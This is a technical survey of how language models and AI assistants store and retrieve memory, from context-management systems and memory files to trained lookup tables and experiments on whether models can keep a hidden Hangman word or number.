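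The context contains fixed instructions, a small block of notes that the model can rewrite (the *working context*), and a queue of recent messages. Outside the context, *recall storage* keeps every message, and *archival storage* keeps documents and other texts of any length. To read either database, the model writes a command, such as a search for "Lyon", and the software runs it and adds the results to the context. The model can issue several commands before it replies, so it can read a second page of results or use the results of one search to choose the next.

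The version of GPT-4 that Packer and colleagues tested had a context window of 8,192 tokens. With their example settings, the software adds a warning when the context is 70% full, at about 5,700 tokens. The model can then save anything important, such as the user's home city, to its notes or to archival storage. When the context is full, the software removes about half a window's worth of messages. It combines them with the previous summary into a new summary, which stays at the front of the queue.

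Ordinary compaction discards the original text, but MemGPT keeps every removed message in recall storage. The model can therefore recover details missing from the summary, but only if it searches for them. When the user moves to Oslo, the model can rewrite the line in its notes, and both her original messages remain in the database.

*Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) calls MemGPT the foundational work on managing context in this way. It later developed into a platform called Letta.

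### A directory of files

In the simplest design, the model keeps notes in ordinary files, without embeddings or a separate extraction step. Anthropic's *Memory tool*, a feature for developers who build on Claude, works this way. The model can view, create, delete and rename files in a directory called /memories, and it can replace text or insert lines in those files. The model requests these operations, and the developer's program carries them out. The program can refuse a request or strip out sensitive information before saving.

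After a user moves from Lyon to Oslo, the model might ask to replace "Home: Lyon" with "Home: Oslo" in preferences.txt. Anthropic recommends that the program reject the change if the old text doesn't appear exactly as quoted or appears more than once. This prevents some accidental edits, but if another file mentions the user's flat in Lyon, that line stays until someone changes it too.

To find a fact, the model looks through the file names and opens the files that seem relevant. Anthropic automatically adds an instruction to check the directory before starting any task and to assume that the context "might be reset at any moment". Whatever the model reads from the files takes up some of the limited context space that they are supposed to free up. Rijo (2026) writes in *Agent memory* that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the index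 file for its project notes.

The designs leave different records of the same move:

| Design | What remains after the move to Oslo |
|---|---|
| Mem0, 2025 pseudocode | Lyon, Oslo, both or neither, depending on the operation |
| Mem0, 2026 version | Both cities, with dates |
| Cloudflare | Both cities, but searches return only Oslo |
| MemGPT | Oslo in the model's notes, and both original messages in recall storage |
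| Directory of files | Oslo, plus any mention of Lyon in other files |

### What a store adds

Each entry in an external store can be identified. A Mem0 entry has an ID and belongs to a particular user, and a file has a path. A program can therefore list everything stored for one user, which is impossible with a KV cache.

People can also inspect a store without knowing in advance what they are looking for. An employee can open a file to see what an assistant has recorded about a customer, whereas Feng and Steinhardt had to run experiments to find the binding labels.

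People can also edit entries separately, for example by replacing Lyon with Oslo without affecting the entry about the user's diet. In a KV cache, changing one slot may not be enough, because later positions may already have copied information from it.

A store can also record where each entry came from. For every change to an entry, Mem0 can show the conversation that led to it, the type of change and the time. If an entry wrongly says that a user once lived in Lyon, someone can find the message that caused the mistake. But the history may also contain information she wants removed. A company that promises to delete her old address has to delete it from the entry, the history, the embeddings and any saved transcripts.

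Files and databases survive when a session ends. For software projects that take several sessions, Anthropic suggests having the model create a progress log and a checklist of features in the first session, then read both at the start of each later session and update the log at the end. A company could save KV caches between sessions instead, but they take up far more space than text and work only with the weights that produced them.

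Text doesn't have this restriction, so different models can share a store. Packer and colleagues ran MemGPT with three OpenAI models. A company can replace its model with a newer one and keep the entries, and users can take their entries to another provider. If the new provider uses a different embedding model, it has to recompute the embeddings, because different embedding models use different coordinates.

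Most of these advantages come from keeping a record in readable text, so a complete transcript would offer many of them too. Short entries are easier to manage than a transcript, though they leave out most of what the user said. She can check fifty sentences in a few minutes, and her address might appear in two of them rather than in forty messages.

### Memory in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini

Deployed assistants increasingly write these entries in the background. ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 with *saved memories*, a list of facts it recorded during a conversation, usually after a strong cue such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July". According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the entries tended to go out of date. In a statement quoted by Thurrott (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that they could also contradict each other and that users had to manage updates by hand.

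In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process, which it calls *dreaming*, that writes memories from past chats without users having to ask ChatGPT to remember something. At first OpenAI used it alongside saved memories and considered it inadequate on its own. In June 2026 the company launched a new version as the basis of memory for all users, starting with paying customers in the United States. OpenAI attributes the planned extension to free accounts partly to a cut in the computing power required, which it puts at roughly fivefold.

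The new process also revises memories as time passes. In OpenAI's example, a memory that the user is going to Singapore in July becomes a memory that she went there in July 2026. In the Lyon example, the process might record the move after several chats about Norwegian rental contracts, even if the user never announced it.

Users can read a summary of these memories, correct or dismiss details, and tell ChatGPT which topics to bring up. Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier* reports that they can also see which information ChatGPT used to personalise a particular answer, and edit or delete it. The summary is less direct than a file because it describes the memories rather than showing the complete store. Users who correct it rely on OpenAI's software to apply the correction to the underlying memories.

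Anthropic gives developers more direct access. The files that Claude writes with the memory tool stay in the developer's own storage, where anyone with access can open them. In its September 2025 announcement, Anthropic reported that combining the tool with automatic clearing of old tool results from the context improved performance by 39% over a baseline in its own tests on an internal set of search tasks. Clearing alone improved performance by 29%, so adding the memory tool raised it by about 8% over clearing alone.

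Anthropic introduced its own "dreaming" as a research preview in May 2026, for a service that runs agents for companies. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes a scheduled process that reviews past sessions and stored memories, looks for patterns such as recurring mistakes, and reorganises the memories. It can combine what several agents have learned separately. Developers can let it change the memories automatically, or they can review each change first and catch mistaken entries before they take effect. According to Anthropic, Harvey, which uses the service for legal work, says completion rates rose about sixfold in its tests.

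Rijo reports that each project in the consumer version of Claude has a separate memory, and that users can edit a summary of what Claude remembers. Google's Gemini keeps facts that users save under a setting called "Personal context" and can also refer to past chats.

In March 2026 Google added a way to bring memories from other assistants into Gemini. *A Durable Synthesis of You* (Gaertner, 2026) describes Google's demonstration. Gemini displays a prompt, which the user copies into her old assistant. The old assistant answers with a text about her, titled "User Onboarding Memory Log" in the demonstration. She pastes this text into Gemini and clicks "Add memory".

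This kind of transfer needs no shared database format, but it depends on the old assistant to write an accurate account of what it has stored. The assistant may omit facts or get them wrong, so the user has good reason to read the text before importing it. Gaertner objects that nobody deliberately wrote the account in Google's example. Software assembled it from remarks over months of chats, and he thinks such a log records the system's interpretation of what people meant more than what they said.

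### Facts that nobody wrote down

A store can return only what a person or program selected for it, usually before anyone knew what the later questions would be. OpenAI admits that ChatGPT with saved memories could seem like a person who jots down a few points and remembers nothing else. Mem0's earlier version often failed to store what the assistant had said, so if the assistant told a user it had booked her flight for 3 March, the store might contain no record of the booking.

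Even a complete set of entries may not include the conclusion that matters. Mem0 gives the example of a user who orders from the same Thai restaurant every Friday for two months. An assistant with eight accurate records of her pad thai orders can look up what she ate on 8 March, but the records don't directly include the fact that she loves Thai food, which the assistant needs to know when she asks where to book dinner. Background synthesis is meant to fill such gaps, but it adds inferences the user never stated and may not agree with.

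Keeping the full transcript, as MemGPT does, protects against bad choices about what to store, but the system still has to find the right passage. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) uses the term "memory blindness" for cases in which an agent has no indication that a crucial fact is in storage. Mem0 acknowledges that with 10 million tokens of history, similar material turns up repeatedly and its search can't always distinguish the right entry from close matches. The user might ask whether she needs a warm coat this weekend, a question that mentions neither Oslo nor her home. If the application doesn't search for her location, or the Oslo entry ranks eleventh in a search that returns ten, nothing shows the model that a relevant fact is missing, and it may answer with the weather in Lyon.

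## The view that memory should be trained into the model

A stored note is useless if the assistant never searches for it. Some researchers would avoid this problem by building the lookup into the network. The model then automatically retrieves information from memory as it processes each token, and training determines how it uses that information.

In *Memory Layers at Scale*, Berges, Oğuz and colleagues (2024) argue for training memory into the model because it saves computation. A model has to learn many simple associations, such as the birthdays of celebrities and the capitals of countries. A standard transformer stores them in the same weights that do the rest of its computing, so it needs more weights to hold more facts, and it has to use all of them for every token. With a trained table, the model can read only a few entries per token.

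Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, add that a transformer has no built-in operation for looking up facts, so it has to reconstruct them by computation. They cite an earlier analysis of how one model recognises "Diana, Princess of Wales". The vector at "Wales" represents a country in the first three layers, a title in layers 4 and 5, and Diana herself only at layer 6. A table could supply the answer in one step and free those layers for harder computation.

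The designs below run from the most closed to the most open:

| Design | What it stores | When the memory changes | What a person can do with one item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that learns while it reads | Weights of a small network | As the model reads | Nothing, because there are no separate items |
| Memory layer | Millions of trained vectors | In training | Find it by experiment |
| Table of phrases | Trained vectors, filed by phrase | In training | Calculate where it is, but not read it |
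| Saved keys and values | The cache for a passage | When software runs the model on the passage | Delete or replace the whole passage |
| Database used from pre-training on | Facts as text | Whenever someone edits it | Read, change or delete it |

Memory layers and phrase tables, the two designs with the most detailed published tests, change only during training, so they can store who wrote a novel but not which city a particular user moved to last month.

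### A network that learns while it reads

*Titans* (2025) describes models that keep older text in a small network whose weights change as the model processes input. Attention covers only a limited window of recent text. Another set of vectors, learned in training and fixed afterward, holds knowledge about the task.

To write to this memory, the model computes a key k and a value v, much as attention does. It feeds the key to the small network M and compares the output with the value. It then adjusts M's weights to make the error smaller. In its simplest form, the update is one step of gradient descent, the method that also trains ordinary networks:

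M_new = M_old − θ ∇‖M_old(k) − v‖²

The gradient, ∇, gives the direction and rate at which the error grows as the weights change, and θ sets the size of the step. *Titans* uses the gradient as its measure of *surprise*. The gradient is large when M's output is far from the value, so the weights change a lot for those associations and little for the ones M already has roughly right.

Suppose M is a single number that starts at 0, the key and the value are both 1, and θ is 0.25. The gradient at the first reading is −2, which moves M to 0.5. If the same pair appears again, the gradient is −1 and M moves to 0.75. At the third reading, the gradient is −0.5. Each repetition is half as surprising as the one before and changes the memory half as much.

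To read from the memory, the model feeds a query to M and uses the output, without searching anything. The memory stays the same size however long the text gets. *Titans* reports contexts of more than 2 million tokens, though a network of fixed size can retain only a limited amount of that text.

Updating the weights also overwrites what they stored. If "I live in Lyon" and "I've just moved to Oslo" produce the same key, one update with the example's step size moves the output halfway from the value for Lyon to the value for Oslo, and a second brings it to three quarters of the way. A KV cache would have kept both entries.

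Surprise is also an imperfect guide to what is worth keeping. *ATLAS* (2025) notes that a memorable event can include parts that are not surprising. In a long account of a wedding, the opening may be unexpected, but the guests' names come at a point where names are predictable. One remedy is to carry over some of the surprise from earlier tokens. *ATLAS* goes further and measures surprise over a stretch of context instead of one token at a time.

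People often call such methods *test-time training*, because the weights change while the model is in use. *ATLAS* uses the term "test time memorization" instead, because typically nothing the model has learned carries over once the memory is cleared. On that account, the small network replaces the KV cache, not a file of notes. Software could save the network's weights between sessions, but nobody could read or delete individual facts in them, because all the associations share the same weights.

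Independent evidence for the design was slow to appear. *Titans Revisited* (2025), an attempt to rebuild the system, reports that the original paper's results were hard to reproduce because it came without code and left several design choices unspecified.

### Memory layers

A memory layer takes the place of the feed-forward part in one or more of a transformer's layers. It contains a long list of keys and values and works much like attention, except that training fixes the keys and values, and they stay the same whatever text the model is reading. For each token, the model picks out the few entries whose keys best match the query q and ignores the rest. With I for the selected entries, the output is:

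y = softmax(K_I q) V_I

This selection would be far too slow if the model compared the query with every key in a memory of a million entries. *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys* (2019) introduced the shortcut that Berges and colleagues use. Each key consists of two halves, and each half comes from its own list of 1,024, which gives just over a million possible keys (1,024 × 1,024). The model splits the query in two and compares each half with the matching list, which takes 2,048 half-length comparisons instead of a million full-length ones. A key's score is the sum of its halves' scores, so the best keys must be combinations of the best halves.

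Berges and colleagues added such memories to a model with 1.3 billion weights and trained it on a trillion tokens. They tested it on two sets of factual questions, which it had to answer without any documents to consult:

| Model | Total weights | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 1.3 billion | 7.8 | 32.6 |
| 1 million entries | 3.4 billion | 13.7 | 42.9 |
| 16 million entries | 35.6 billion | 20.1 | 58.7 |
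| 64 million entries | 138.7 billion | 20.8 | 62.1 |
| Llama 2 7B, no memory | 7 billion | 25.1 | 64.0 |

The largest memory nearly triples the score on Natural Questions while adding almost no computation per token. But a memory of 16 million entries achieves most of that gain, and quadrupling its size adds only 0.6 points. Llama 2 7B, with a twentieth of the weights, still scores higher on both tests, though it needed ten times as much training computation, which memory layers are meant to reduce.

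Many large models already save computation by using a *mixture of experts*, in which the feed-forward part consists of many smaller networks, called experts, and each token uses only a few of them. This design also adds weights without much extra work per token, so it is a fairer comparison for the memory model than a plain model is. A mixture of experts with 3.5 billion weights scored 8.1 on Natural Questions and 31.5 on TriviaQA, well below the memory model of about the same size.

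The benefit is smaller in larger models. Adding 64 billion memory weights to a model with 8 billion raised its TriviaQA score from 63.6 to 68.2 and its score on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, from 59.7 to 63.0. Its score on one of two programming tests fell by 2 points. Replacing too many feed-forward layers with memory also hurt performance. Three memory layers that shared one set of entries worked better than one, but six were no better than one, so memory can't do everything the feed-forward layers do.

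Memory layers are slowed mostly by moving data. Graphics chips are built for arithmetic, but a memory layer does little arithmetic and fetches entries from all over a large table. Berges and colleagues had to write their own software to make these fetches about six times faster, and they acknowledge that large-scale use would still take substantial engineering.

Every entry has an index number, so a programmer could record which entries a model reads when it answers a question about Thailand, then set those entries to zero. But no entry is labeled "capital of Thailand". Each entry in the largest model is a list of 2,048 numbers, and the model blends several entries to produce an answer and may use the same ones for other facts. Berges and colleagues hope that memory layers will eventually let models learn continually and forget less, because each training token changes only a few entries.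 Their experiments measure accuracy and don't test whether anyone can correct or remove a single fact.

### A table filed by phrase

Engram, which Cheng and colleagues developed at DeepSeek and Peking University, finds its entries by the words themselves. Suppose the model has just read "Princess of Wales", with one token per word. At "Wales", the software does the following:

1. It converts the tokens to a standard form, so that "Wales" and "wales" count as the same.
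2. It takes the last two tokens ("of wales") and the last three ("princess of wales").
3. It puts each phrase through eight *hash functions*, fixed arithmetic recipes that turn a phrase into a row number. This gives 16 rows in 16 tables.
4. It joins the vectors in those rows into one memory vector e.
5. It multiplies e by trained matrices to get a key and a value, and compares the key with the current residual vector h to get a *gate*, a number between 0 and 1.
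6. It multiplies the value by the gate, smooths the result over neighbouring positions and adds it to the residual stream.

The formula for the gate resembles an attention score:

gate = σ(norm(h) · norm(W_K e) / √d)

Here norm puts the vectors on a common scale, W_K is the matrix that produces the key, d is the vectors' dimension, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The gate is necessary because the table supplies the same rows for a phrase in every context. If the text is about a pub called the Princess of Wales, a gate near zero keeps out most of what the table supplies for that phrase.

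A memory layer can't begin its search until the model has computed the query, but Engram's row numbers depend only on the text, so the software can fetch the rows while earlier layers are still running. The tables can therefore sit in a server's ordinary memory, which is much larger than a graphics chip's. With a table of 100 billion weights stored this way, a model with 8 billion weights produced text only 2.8% more slowly.

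To test whether the table is worth its space, Cheng and colleagues trained two models with 26.7 billion weights each on the same 262 billion tokens. The first was a mixture of experts with 72 selectable experts. The second had 17 fewer selectable experts and a table of 5.7 billion weights in their place. Both models used 3.8 billion weights per token.

| Test | Experts only | Experts and table |
|---|---|---|
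| PopQA (facts about obscure subjects) | 19.2 | 19.4 |
| TriviaQA (general trivia) | 48.8 | 50.7 |
| MMLU (broad exam questions) | 57.4 | 60.4 |
| BBH (reasoning puzzles) | 50.9 | 55.9 |
| Finding several items in a long text | 84.2 | 97.0 |

The gains in factual recall are among the smallest, although one would expect a table of phrases to help most with facts. Cheng and colleagues' explanation is that the early layers no longer have to assemble Diana from "Princess", "of" and "Wales", so the model can start on the actual problem sooner, and attention has more capacity left for distant parts of the text. When they compared the two networks' internal vectors, layer 5 of the model with the table most resembled roughly layer 12 of the model without it. This similarity fits the explanation, but it can't show that freeing the early layers caused the better reasoning.

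The table complements the experts. In tests on smaller models, the models performed best when the table had 20 to 25% of the weights that a token doesn't use. A larger share made them worse, because a fixed table can't do reasoning that depends on the context.

Cheng and colleagues also switched the table off in the finished model. The model then kept only 29 to 44% of its score on factual tests, but 81 to 93% on reading comprehension, where the answer is in the text. They conclude that the model mainly stores its facts in the table. But the model trained without a table did almost as well on PopQA, so it must have stored much the same facts in its experts. The table changes where a model stores what it has learned and reduces the computation needed for recall, but this comparison gives no reason to think that a model needs a table to store facts.

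### Lookup tables in the models of 2026

At least two model families released in 2026 have such tables. One is DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which DeepSeek (2026) introduced on 10 September. According to the technical report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the model has 552 billion weights in its main network and another 196 billion in Engram tables. The 48 tables cover phrases of two, three and four tokens, and each has about 16 million rows of 256 numbers.

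Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has 125 billion weights, plus another 51 billion in a phrase table, according to *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026). *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) reports that the designers tried the table at several depths and found none consistently best, and that spreading it over several layers brought no consistent benefit. The designers put the table at layer 2, where the software can fetch its rows while the first layer is computing.

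Whether these count as frontier models is debatable. In DeepSeek's own tests, V4.1-Flash matched the best closed models on standard agent benchmarks but trailed larger ones on scientific tasks that need expert knowledge. Neither company's report shows what the closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google contain.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Gate Decide*, examined the DeepSeek model independently of the company. When they set its tables to zero, its score on PopQA fell from 52.4 to 15.6. The model still answered in well-formed sentences, but the facts were wrong.

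Chen and colleagues also traced what happened when the model was asked who wrote *The Pianoplayers*. The gate was nearly shut (0.035) at the word "The" and opened to between 0.20 and 0.26 at the three tokens that make up "Pianoplayers". With the tables at their normal precision, the model correctly named Anthony Burgess. When they stored the tables with only about one bit per number, it named Ellen Gilchrist. This coarser storage lowered scores by 6.2 points on the least popular quarter of subjects but only 1.5 on the most popular.

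The tables take up 203 gigabytes, 40% of the files that make up the model. If a company keeps them on its eight graphics chips to avoid fetching them, the space left for the KV cache is nine times smaller. Knowledge from training then takes up memory that could be used for the text the model is processing. To save space, Chen and colleagues keep a coarse version of the tables on the chips, calculate the gate from that, and fetch the finer detail only where the gate is large. This shrinks the tables' share of chip memory almost eightfold. They put the loss on PopQA at 0.2 to about 1 point, depending on how much detail the software fetches.

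Engram's entries are easier to find than those of a memory layer, because anyone with the model's files can work out which rows belong to "Pianoplayers" without running the network. But a row's 256 numbers mix together whatever was useful after that phrase during training, so the row doesn't contain a sentence about Anthony Burgess, or even a single fact. Other phrases also share the row. DeepSeek's model distinguishes about 99,000 standard tokens, which gives nearly 10 billion possible pairs, or roughly 600 for each of a table's 16 million rows. Most of those pairs never occur in real text, and two phrases are unlikely to share a row in all eight tables, but some overlap is unavoidable.

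If a publisher erased the right rows to make the model forget who wrote the book, the model could therefore also lose everything else stored under the title, along with small parts of what it knows about other phrases. Judging by the larger tests, it might then name another author instead of saying it doesn't know.

### Keys and values saved in advance

A company could also run the model over its reference documents in advance, save the resulting keys and values, and load those for a document when it becomes relevant. The model can then attend to the document as if it had just read it, without processing it again. *Memory³* (2024) builds a language model around such memories. Kfir and Kfir's plan for personal assistants applies the same idea to past conversations.

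The obvious objection to storing caches is their size. With Llama-3-70B, the caches for a thousand documents of 10,000 tokens each would take up 3.3 terabytes. Newer models have weakened this objection. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports 890 bytes per token for the part of the cache that grows with the text. At that rate, the library takes 8.9 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick but is still about 200 times the size of the text. The 890-byte figure excludes a separate cache for the most recent tokens, which the software can rebuild approximately by running the model over them again.

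DeepSeek shrinks its key-value cache in several ways. Some layers share one set of keys and values, each stored number takes about 4 bits, and the second half of the network derives its long-range keys and values from the output of the first half. The company's software already saves such caches on disk to reuse them when another request begins with the same text.

A saved cache is easier to inspect and manage than a table of phrases because it comes from a particular document. A program can label each cache with its document's title and date, list the documents it has stored, and delete one without affecting the rest. Deletion removes the contents unless the model also learned them in training. But nobody can read or correct the cache itself. Correcting it or changing the model requires processing the text again, so a company that maintains these memories has to keep the text too.

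### A model that learns to look facts up

*Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025) describes the most open design, which keeps facts as text in a database and trains the model not to memorise them.

Suppose a training text contains the sentence "Ada Rossi was born in Turin". The version the model trains on has a database query before "Turin". The query names an entity (Ada Rossi) and a relation (birthplace). The database's reply, "Turin", comes next, followed by the sentence's own last word, "Turin".

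In ordinary training, the model has to predict every token, and its weights change to make the right one more probable. Here, the tokens that come from the database don't count. With m = 0 for those tokens and m = 1 for all others, the *loss*, the quantity that training reduces, is:

L = − Σ_t m_t log p(x_t | all earlier tokens)

The tokens of the query have m = 1, so the model learns when to query the database and what to query for. The "Turin" returned by the database has m = 0, so training doesn't reward the model for predicting it. The "Turin" in the sentence itself counts toward the loss, but the answer is already in the context by then, and an induction head could copy it without any knowledge of Ada Rossi. Training on this sentence therefore never rewards the model for connecting her with Turin in its weights.

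The finished model writes until it produces a marker that starts a query, and then names the entity and the relation. The software finds the matching record and adds the value to the context, and the model continues writing. Each lookup causes a pause, and the query and its answer take up tokens, but the model predicted unseen text better than an ordinary one throughout training. Some of that advantage arises because the database supplies facts that an ordinary model has to predict on its own.

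This memory meets every condition for being explicit. A person can read the record for Ada Rossi, change Turin to Milan, or delete the record without changing any weights. The masking discourages memorisation but can't rule it out. If another training text mentions "the Turin-born painter Ada Rossi" and nobody has turned that phrase into a query, the model learns the connection in its weights, and deleting the record won't remove it.

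Deleting a record can also cause the search to return the wrong one. The software compares embeddings, as Mem0 does, instead of requiring an exact match, because the model may write "place of birth" where the database has "birthplace". After Ada Rossi's record is deleted, the closest remaining match might be Ada Russo's. Unless the software requires a minimum similarity, the model then receives Russo's birthplace and copies it into its answer.

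Because the model has learned to query the database for facts, the database could also accept new ones after training, such as the city a user has just moved to. A record with the user as the entity and home city as the relation would easily store "Oslo". Her old neighbourhood in Lyon would need a second record with dates, and her reasons for moving would be hard to express as an entity and a relation.

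## Can a model hold a secret it has not written down?

The memories described so far store things that somebody stated or that the training data contained. Hosting Hangman requires a different kind of memory. The host has to choose a word, keep it secret from the player and give answers that fit it for the rest of the game. If a model hosts and nobody writes the word down, only its activations could carry the word from one turn to the next.

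*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) describes hangman games in November 2025 in which three commercial assistants were each supposed to hold the secret word. Gemini 3 displays a summary of its *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. It chose "galaxy" and showed the player six blanks. When the player asked for an A, the next summary gave the secret word as "jungle", and Gemini replied that there was no A. ChatGPT and Claude also played on as though they had a word. When asked directly, all three acknowledged that the conversation didn't contain one.

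Gemini had written "galaxy" in its reasoning, but it could not read that reasoning on the next turn. Baldelli and colleagues, citing documentation from OpenAI and Hugging Face, say that chat interfaces in 2025 typically discard the reasoning after each reply because it is long and would soon fill the context. A provider could change this in the software without changing the model. Once the reasoning is deleted, the model's activations on the next turn depend only on the visible conversation and any fixed instructions.

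### The argument from identical transcripts

Baldelli and colleagues claim that no model in this position can host the game properly, however large it is. They define a *public-only chat agent* as a system whose replies depend only on the visible conversation:

y_t ~ π(· | H_{t−1}, x_t)

Here H_{t−1} is the conversation before turn t, x_t is the user's new message and y_t is the reply. The function π gives a probability for every possible reply, and the software randomly picks one according to those probabilities.

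In a *private state interactive task*, the assistant chooses a secret s from a set D and then must answer according to a fixed rule R(s, H_{t−1}, x_t). In Hangman, D is a dictionary, and R gives the positions of the guessed letter in the secret word.

A good host has to meet two conditions. *Hidden-state consistency* means every reply is what R gives for some fixed secret. *Public underdetermination* means at least one other word still fits the conversation until the rules single out one word. No public-only agent can guarantee both, according to the theorem.

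Suppose the player has guessed D, A and T, and the board shows six letters with A in third place and T at the end. Both "planet" and "quaint" fit. The player then guesses E. If the secret is "planet", the host has to put an E in fifth place, and if it is "quaint", the host has to say there is no E. The conversation is the same in both cases, so a public-only agent has the same reply probabilities in both and can't be certain to give the right answer in each. If it answered at random, some of its replies would be wrong whichever word was the secret.

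### A word that the weights determine

The proof assumes that the same conversation can occur with either secret. This is false for a model that always uses "planet". Such a model is a public-only agent, because its replies depend only on the conversation and its fixed weights. Its answers always fit "planet", which is all that hidden-state consistency requires. The player also cannot rule out "quaint", so the model meets both conditions as Baldelli and colleagues define them.

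The proof's conclusion is only that consistency must fail "for some secret", meaning that no public-only agent can answer correctly for every word the conversation allows. But a host needs only one word per game.

A host that always chose "planet" would be predictable after the first game, but its word could vary with its opening reply. The software samples that reply, so one game might begin with "Great, I have a word" and another with "Okay, I'm ready". If training had given the model a fixed rule linking such differences to different secrets, the model could work out its word from the opening at every turn, or compute it once and look it up in the KV cache afterwards. The player wouldn't know the rule, but anyone with the weights could run the same conversation and recover the word.

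The argument does rule out a silent choice that neither the weights nor the conversation determines, because the weights and tokens determine a transformer's cache. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) gives the example of a model told to choose a number secretly and reply only "DONE". Every run that reaches this reply has the same text and therefore, apart from rounding errors, the same activations. Activations can represent something the text doesn't state, such as a number, but it must be the same in every run of the model with that text.

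Whether current models work out a stable secret in this way is a question for experiments.

### Five candidate words

Baldelli and colleagues tested four open models, with 20 to 235 billion weights, in 50 games for each combination of model and memory design. After four turns, they copied the conversation into separate branches. In one branch, they asked the model to reveal its word. In each of five others, they asked whether the secret was a particular candidate word. All five candidates fitted the board, and one was the word the model had revealed. To pass, the model had to say yes to that word and no to the other four. If the model gave away the word early, the game counted as a failure.

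They ran the same test on a medical exercise called the Diagnosis Simulator, in which the model chooses a hidden illness and answers a trainee's questions about symptoms. The table gives the range of pass rates across the four models.

| What the model could read besides the visible conversation | Hangman | Diagnosis Simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2–12% | 2–26% |
| Entries from one of four memory products | 0–14% | 0–50% |
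| All its earlier private reasoning | 82–98% | 16–82% |
| A private note that it rewrote when it chose to | 12–78% | 14–50% |
| A private note that the software had it rewrite every turn | 76–100% | 18–96% |

A host with no word could pass by luck. If it says yes to each candidate with probability 1/5, its chance of passing is 1/5 × (4/5)⁴, or about 8%, which is the best any fixed probability can give. The plain models averaged 7.5% in Hangman, so they did about as well as a host that guesses.

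The four memory products, Mem0, A-Mem, LightMem and MemoryOS, store what the conversation contains, so they miss a secret word that never appears in it. In one game, Mem0's entries recorded that the user wanted to guess the letter H and that the game allowed six lives. The private notes worked because they contained the secret. After each turn, before the software discarded the reasoning, a separate call to the model read it and saved anything useful. One note recorded that the secret was "puzzle", along with the remaining lives and the letters guessed so far. Most notes were under 100 tokens, about a tenth of the size of the retained reasoning.

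Baldelli and colleagues call these notes private working memory, but a developer can open and edit them like any other text. The results therefore support the need for an external record that the player can't see, not for a new kind of internal memory. The record also has to be updated reliably. Qwen3-32B passed 92% of Hangman games when the software made it rewrite the note every turn, but only 12% when updates were left to the model.

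The medical results are harder to interpret. Qwen3-32B passed only 16% of the time with all its reasoning available and 18% with the compulsory note. It tended to name the illness during the conversation, and better memory can't prevent that. GPT-OSS-120B passed 50% of the time with Mem0, against 26% with no memory, although Mem0's entries come from the conversation and shouldn't include a hidden illness. This is possibly because the model strongly favours one diagnosis, sarcoidosis, when someone asks it to reveal the secret. Such a preference can produce matching answers in separate branches without any stored choice, and the test can't distinguish a preference from a stored choice.

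Favouring one word didn't help GPT-OSS-120B in Hangman. It revealed "planet" more often than any other word, but passed only 12% of games without a private record, usually failing by saying yes to several candidate words. The timing of the questions also made little difference. When Baldelli and colleagues ran further games and branched the conversation after two, four, six or eight turns, the model passed 8–18% of the time without a record and 96–98% with the compulsory note.

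### When the probabilities of "yes" add up to one

In *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) looked for unwritten choices with a simpler game. They told 17 models to think of a number from 1 to 10 and, after a stock acknowledgement, asked whether it was a particular number. They asked each question 200 times, each time in a separate conversation.

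If a model chooses a number x before it sees the question and answers honestly, then exactly one of the ten possible questions gets a yes. This is true for every x, so the probabilities of a yes must add up to one:

Σᵢ P(yes | question i) = Σₓ P(x) × 1 = 1

Eleven of the 17 models scored 0.05 or less because they almost always answered no. An August 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 1.085, and Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.98.

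An honest model that has chosen a number should score near one, but that score doesn't prove that a model has chosen. A model with no number that says yes to each question 10% of the time also scores exactly one. The difference would appear if someone asked about all ten numbers in the same game. A model with a number would say yes exactly once. If the random answers were independent, the model without a number would never say yes in about 35% of games and would say it more than once in 26%.

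GPT-4o's good score looks like a coincidence, because it changed greatly with the range of numbers. With three numbers to choose from, the probabilities added up to 2.18, as though the model would say yes to more than two of the three. With 20 numbers, they added up to 0.08.

A score far from one is better evidence that the model chose no number, but only if the model answers honestly. A model that had chosen 7 and denied it to prolong the game would score zero too. All the trials also began with the same text, so by Shkolnikov's argument no trial could have had its own number. The test could at most detect a default number that the model arrives at every time.

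GPT-4o may have had such a default. When Huang and colleagues made the sampling nearly deterministic, it said yes to 7 in about 90% of trials and to any other number in at most about 9%, and the yes rates summed to 0.985. But people also tend to say 7 when asked for a number, so the model may have judged 7 to be a likely answer when it read the question, without having settled on it earlier.

### Contradictions about an elephant

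Huang and colleagues also asked two models to think of an object and answer up to 250 comparison questions, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant. A trial failed as soon as no object on a list of 60 fit all the answers. GPT-4o completed 13.5% of 200 trials without contradicting itself, and GPT-4o mini completed none. Huang and colleagues attribute these failures mainly to the lack of a persistent hidden object.

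The control experiments suggest another cause. Reminding GPT-4o of its object at every turn raised its pass rate only to 21%. Also supplying the correct rankings by weight, length and the other properties raised it to 27.5%, so the model still contradicted itself in more than 70% of trials. Over 250 questions, a contradictory answer about once in 200 comparisons is enough to produce that pass rate. The game mostly measures whether a model can make a long series of comparisons without an error, so it provides little evidence about hidden memory.

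The third test was a number trick. The user asks the model to think of four numbers and repeat the list, then gives instructions to move some numbers, set one aside and remove the rest until a single number remains. Following the steps correctly leaves a number that matches the one set aside. Models that answered without writing out any reasoning got a match in at most 26% of 150 trials, and most scored under 6%. Among models trained to reason at length, the rate ranged from 36% for o4-mini to 100% for DeepSeek-R1.

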